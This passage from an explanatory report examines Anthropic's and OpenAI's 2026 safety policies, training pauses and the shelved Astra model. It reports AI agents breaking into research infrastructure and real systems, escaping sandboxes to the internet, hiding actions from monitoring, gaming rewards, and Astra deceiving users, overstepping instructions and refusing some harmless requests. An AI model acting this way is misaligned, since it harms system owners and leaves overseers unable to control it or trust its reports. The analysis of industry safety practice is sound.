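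In the policy, Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. This argument depends on how much influence Anthropic has over those developers. Suppose its next model would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe without full safeguards, and a careless rival's model has a 10% chance. If Anthropic pauses, the total risk is 10%. If it carries on and the rival doesn't change, the total is 14.5%. Anthropic's research and example would have to cut the rival's risk to about 5% for carrying on to be no worse than pausing. That would take a lot of influence, and carrying on is also better for Anthropic's revenue.

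Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Withdrawing the promise in advance was more honest than breaking it under pressure, but now nobody will find out whether the company would have kept it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

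### Why a weaker promise is not yet a less safe model

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards when it dropped the promise. The next day, Claude still had the same protections against helping with chemical and biological weapons, so its users were no less safe.

The new policy's effect would come later, when somebody at Anthropic asks for a delay and can no longer point to a rule that requires it. Such rules seem to matter, since Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous requests because it needed them to comply with the old policy. To show that the new policy has made a model less safe, critics would need to find a safeguard that Anthropic postponed or a model that it released without one.

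An earlier revision comes closer. In May 2025, Anthropic first applied its stricter ASL-3 protections to some of its models. On May 14, it narrowed the threats that the security part of the standard had to protect against. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended this to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic reasoned that criminals were more likely to get around the model's filters than to steal the model. That may be right, and there is no sign that competition was the motive. But the company relaxed a requirement in the month it took effect, which has a more immediate effect than dropping a promise about future models.

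The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four new versions since the February one, so anyone holding the company to a promise first needs to check which version applies.

### How long the training stopped

In 2026 each company had to decide whether to slow down when the other might not. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran code during training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, mentioned earlier, followed the agents' attack on Hugging Face.

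On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the release delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) but judged that the model's safeguards were now good enough for release.

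Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In response, it paused some of its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models.

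| Company | What stopped | How long | Trigger | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | Attack on Hugging Face | Smaller-scale work, under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack and Astra's abilities | That run, though some smaller ones stayed on hold |
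| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Incidents disclosed on 30 July and 4 August | Most of the training by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days in September | A research model reached the internet | Training on 1 October, without internet access |

The dates of the last pause come from OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably an error.

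These pauses were partial. During the summer, OpenAI continued other research and work on customer-facing products (Fortune, 2026). In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused part of its training. Both statements can be true because the pause covered only the higher-risk environments, but outsiders who read the first would have had little reason to suspect a pause.

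During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. However, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but as of late October the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

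The August slowdown also shows that a written promise can affect a decision. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. Some Astra training continued under OpenAI's strictest security controls, and whether that kept the promise depends on when the company decided what the safeguards should be. But OpenAI had a rule requiring caution at this point, the kind of rule Anthropic gave up in February.

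### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had launched that month. In internal tests, Astra was more deceptive than the earlier model and sometimes went beyond its instructions without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn’t quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Astra also did worse than the earlier model in two safety evaluations, but the original report did not identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

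This is better evidence that OpenAI will give up revenue for safety than the training pauses are, because the reason was a test result and not an attack on another company. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch, and here it publicly did so.

The cancellation was probably embarrassing because OpenAI's annual developer conference began the next day, but it may not have been very expensive. OpenAI had added two other GPT-6 models the week before and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Customers could also keep using the existing Astra.

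GPT-6.1's faults were also bad for business. A company that asks an AI agent to update its accounts will be angry if the agent changes something else and conceals it. As Klein and Leffler would expect, OpenAI's reputation gave it a reason to hold the model back. Withdrawing a deceptive agent is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would withdraw a flattering companion that its users loved.

### The price of stopping and of going on

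Neither company has said how much revenue its pauses cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their answers. OpenAI also accepted that Astra would refuse some harmless requests. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for an earlier model, but OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

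Even a company that cared only about money might pause, as a rough calculation for Anthropic shows. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $630 million a week in the first half of 2026. Suppose a pause delays a new model by three weeks, and the company loses 5% of its sales to rivals during that time. The loss is about $94 million. If continuing would raise the chance of a $2 billion incident by 5 percentage points, the expected cost is $100 million, so pausing is slightly cheaper. If it would raise the chance by only 1 point, the expected cost is $20 million, and a company that cared only about money would keep training.

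The incidents probably moved both companies towards the first case. Their models had just broken into real systems, regulators and journalists were watching, and Florida had already sued OpenAI. Both companies were also preparing for stock-market listings, which made delays more awkward, but another attack could have been disastrous. The summer pauses show that pursuing revenue doesn't always mean going faster, but not that either company put safety ahead of its own financial interest.

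Decisions made before the incidents are more informative. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. That spring it also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. No public scandal forced these measures. But fixing faulty training tasks also improves the product, and Anthropic described the measures only at the end of August, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful.

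Competition did not stop OpenAI from pausing first. Anthropic had not disclosed a pause when OpenAI announced its August pause, so OpenAI could not count on its main rival slowing down too. This is evidence against a strict version of the race model, although a delay of a few weeks may not have threatened OpenAI's position. A six-month delay while a competitor kept releasing better models would be a harder test, and neither company is known to have accepted one.

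Anthropic and OpenAI now both want rules that would also bind their rivals. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development across the industry as soon as possible. OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor their most advanced models during training. Such rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious by requiring caution from everyone, though a company may also favour rules that it already meets and its competitors do not.

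In September 2026, OpenAI promised to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, slowing or stopping development if necessary. Unlike Anthropic's remaining promises, this one does not depend on what competitors do. But OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable, so it could keep the promise without ever pausing.
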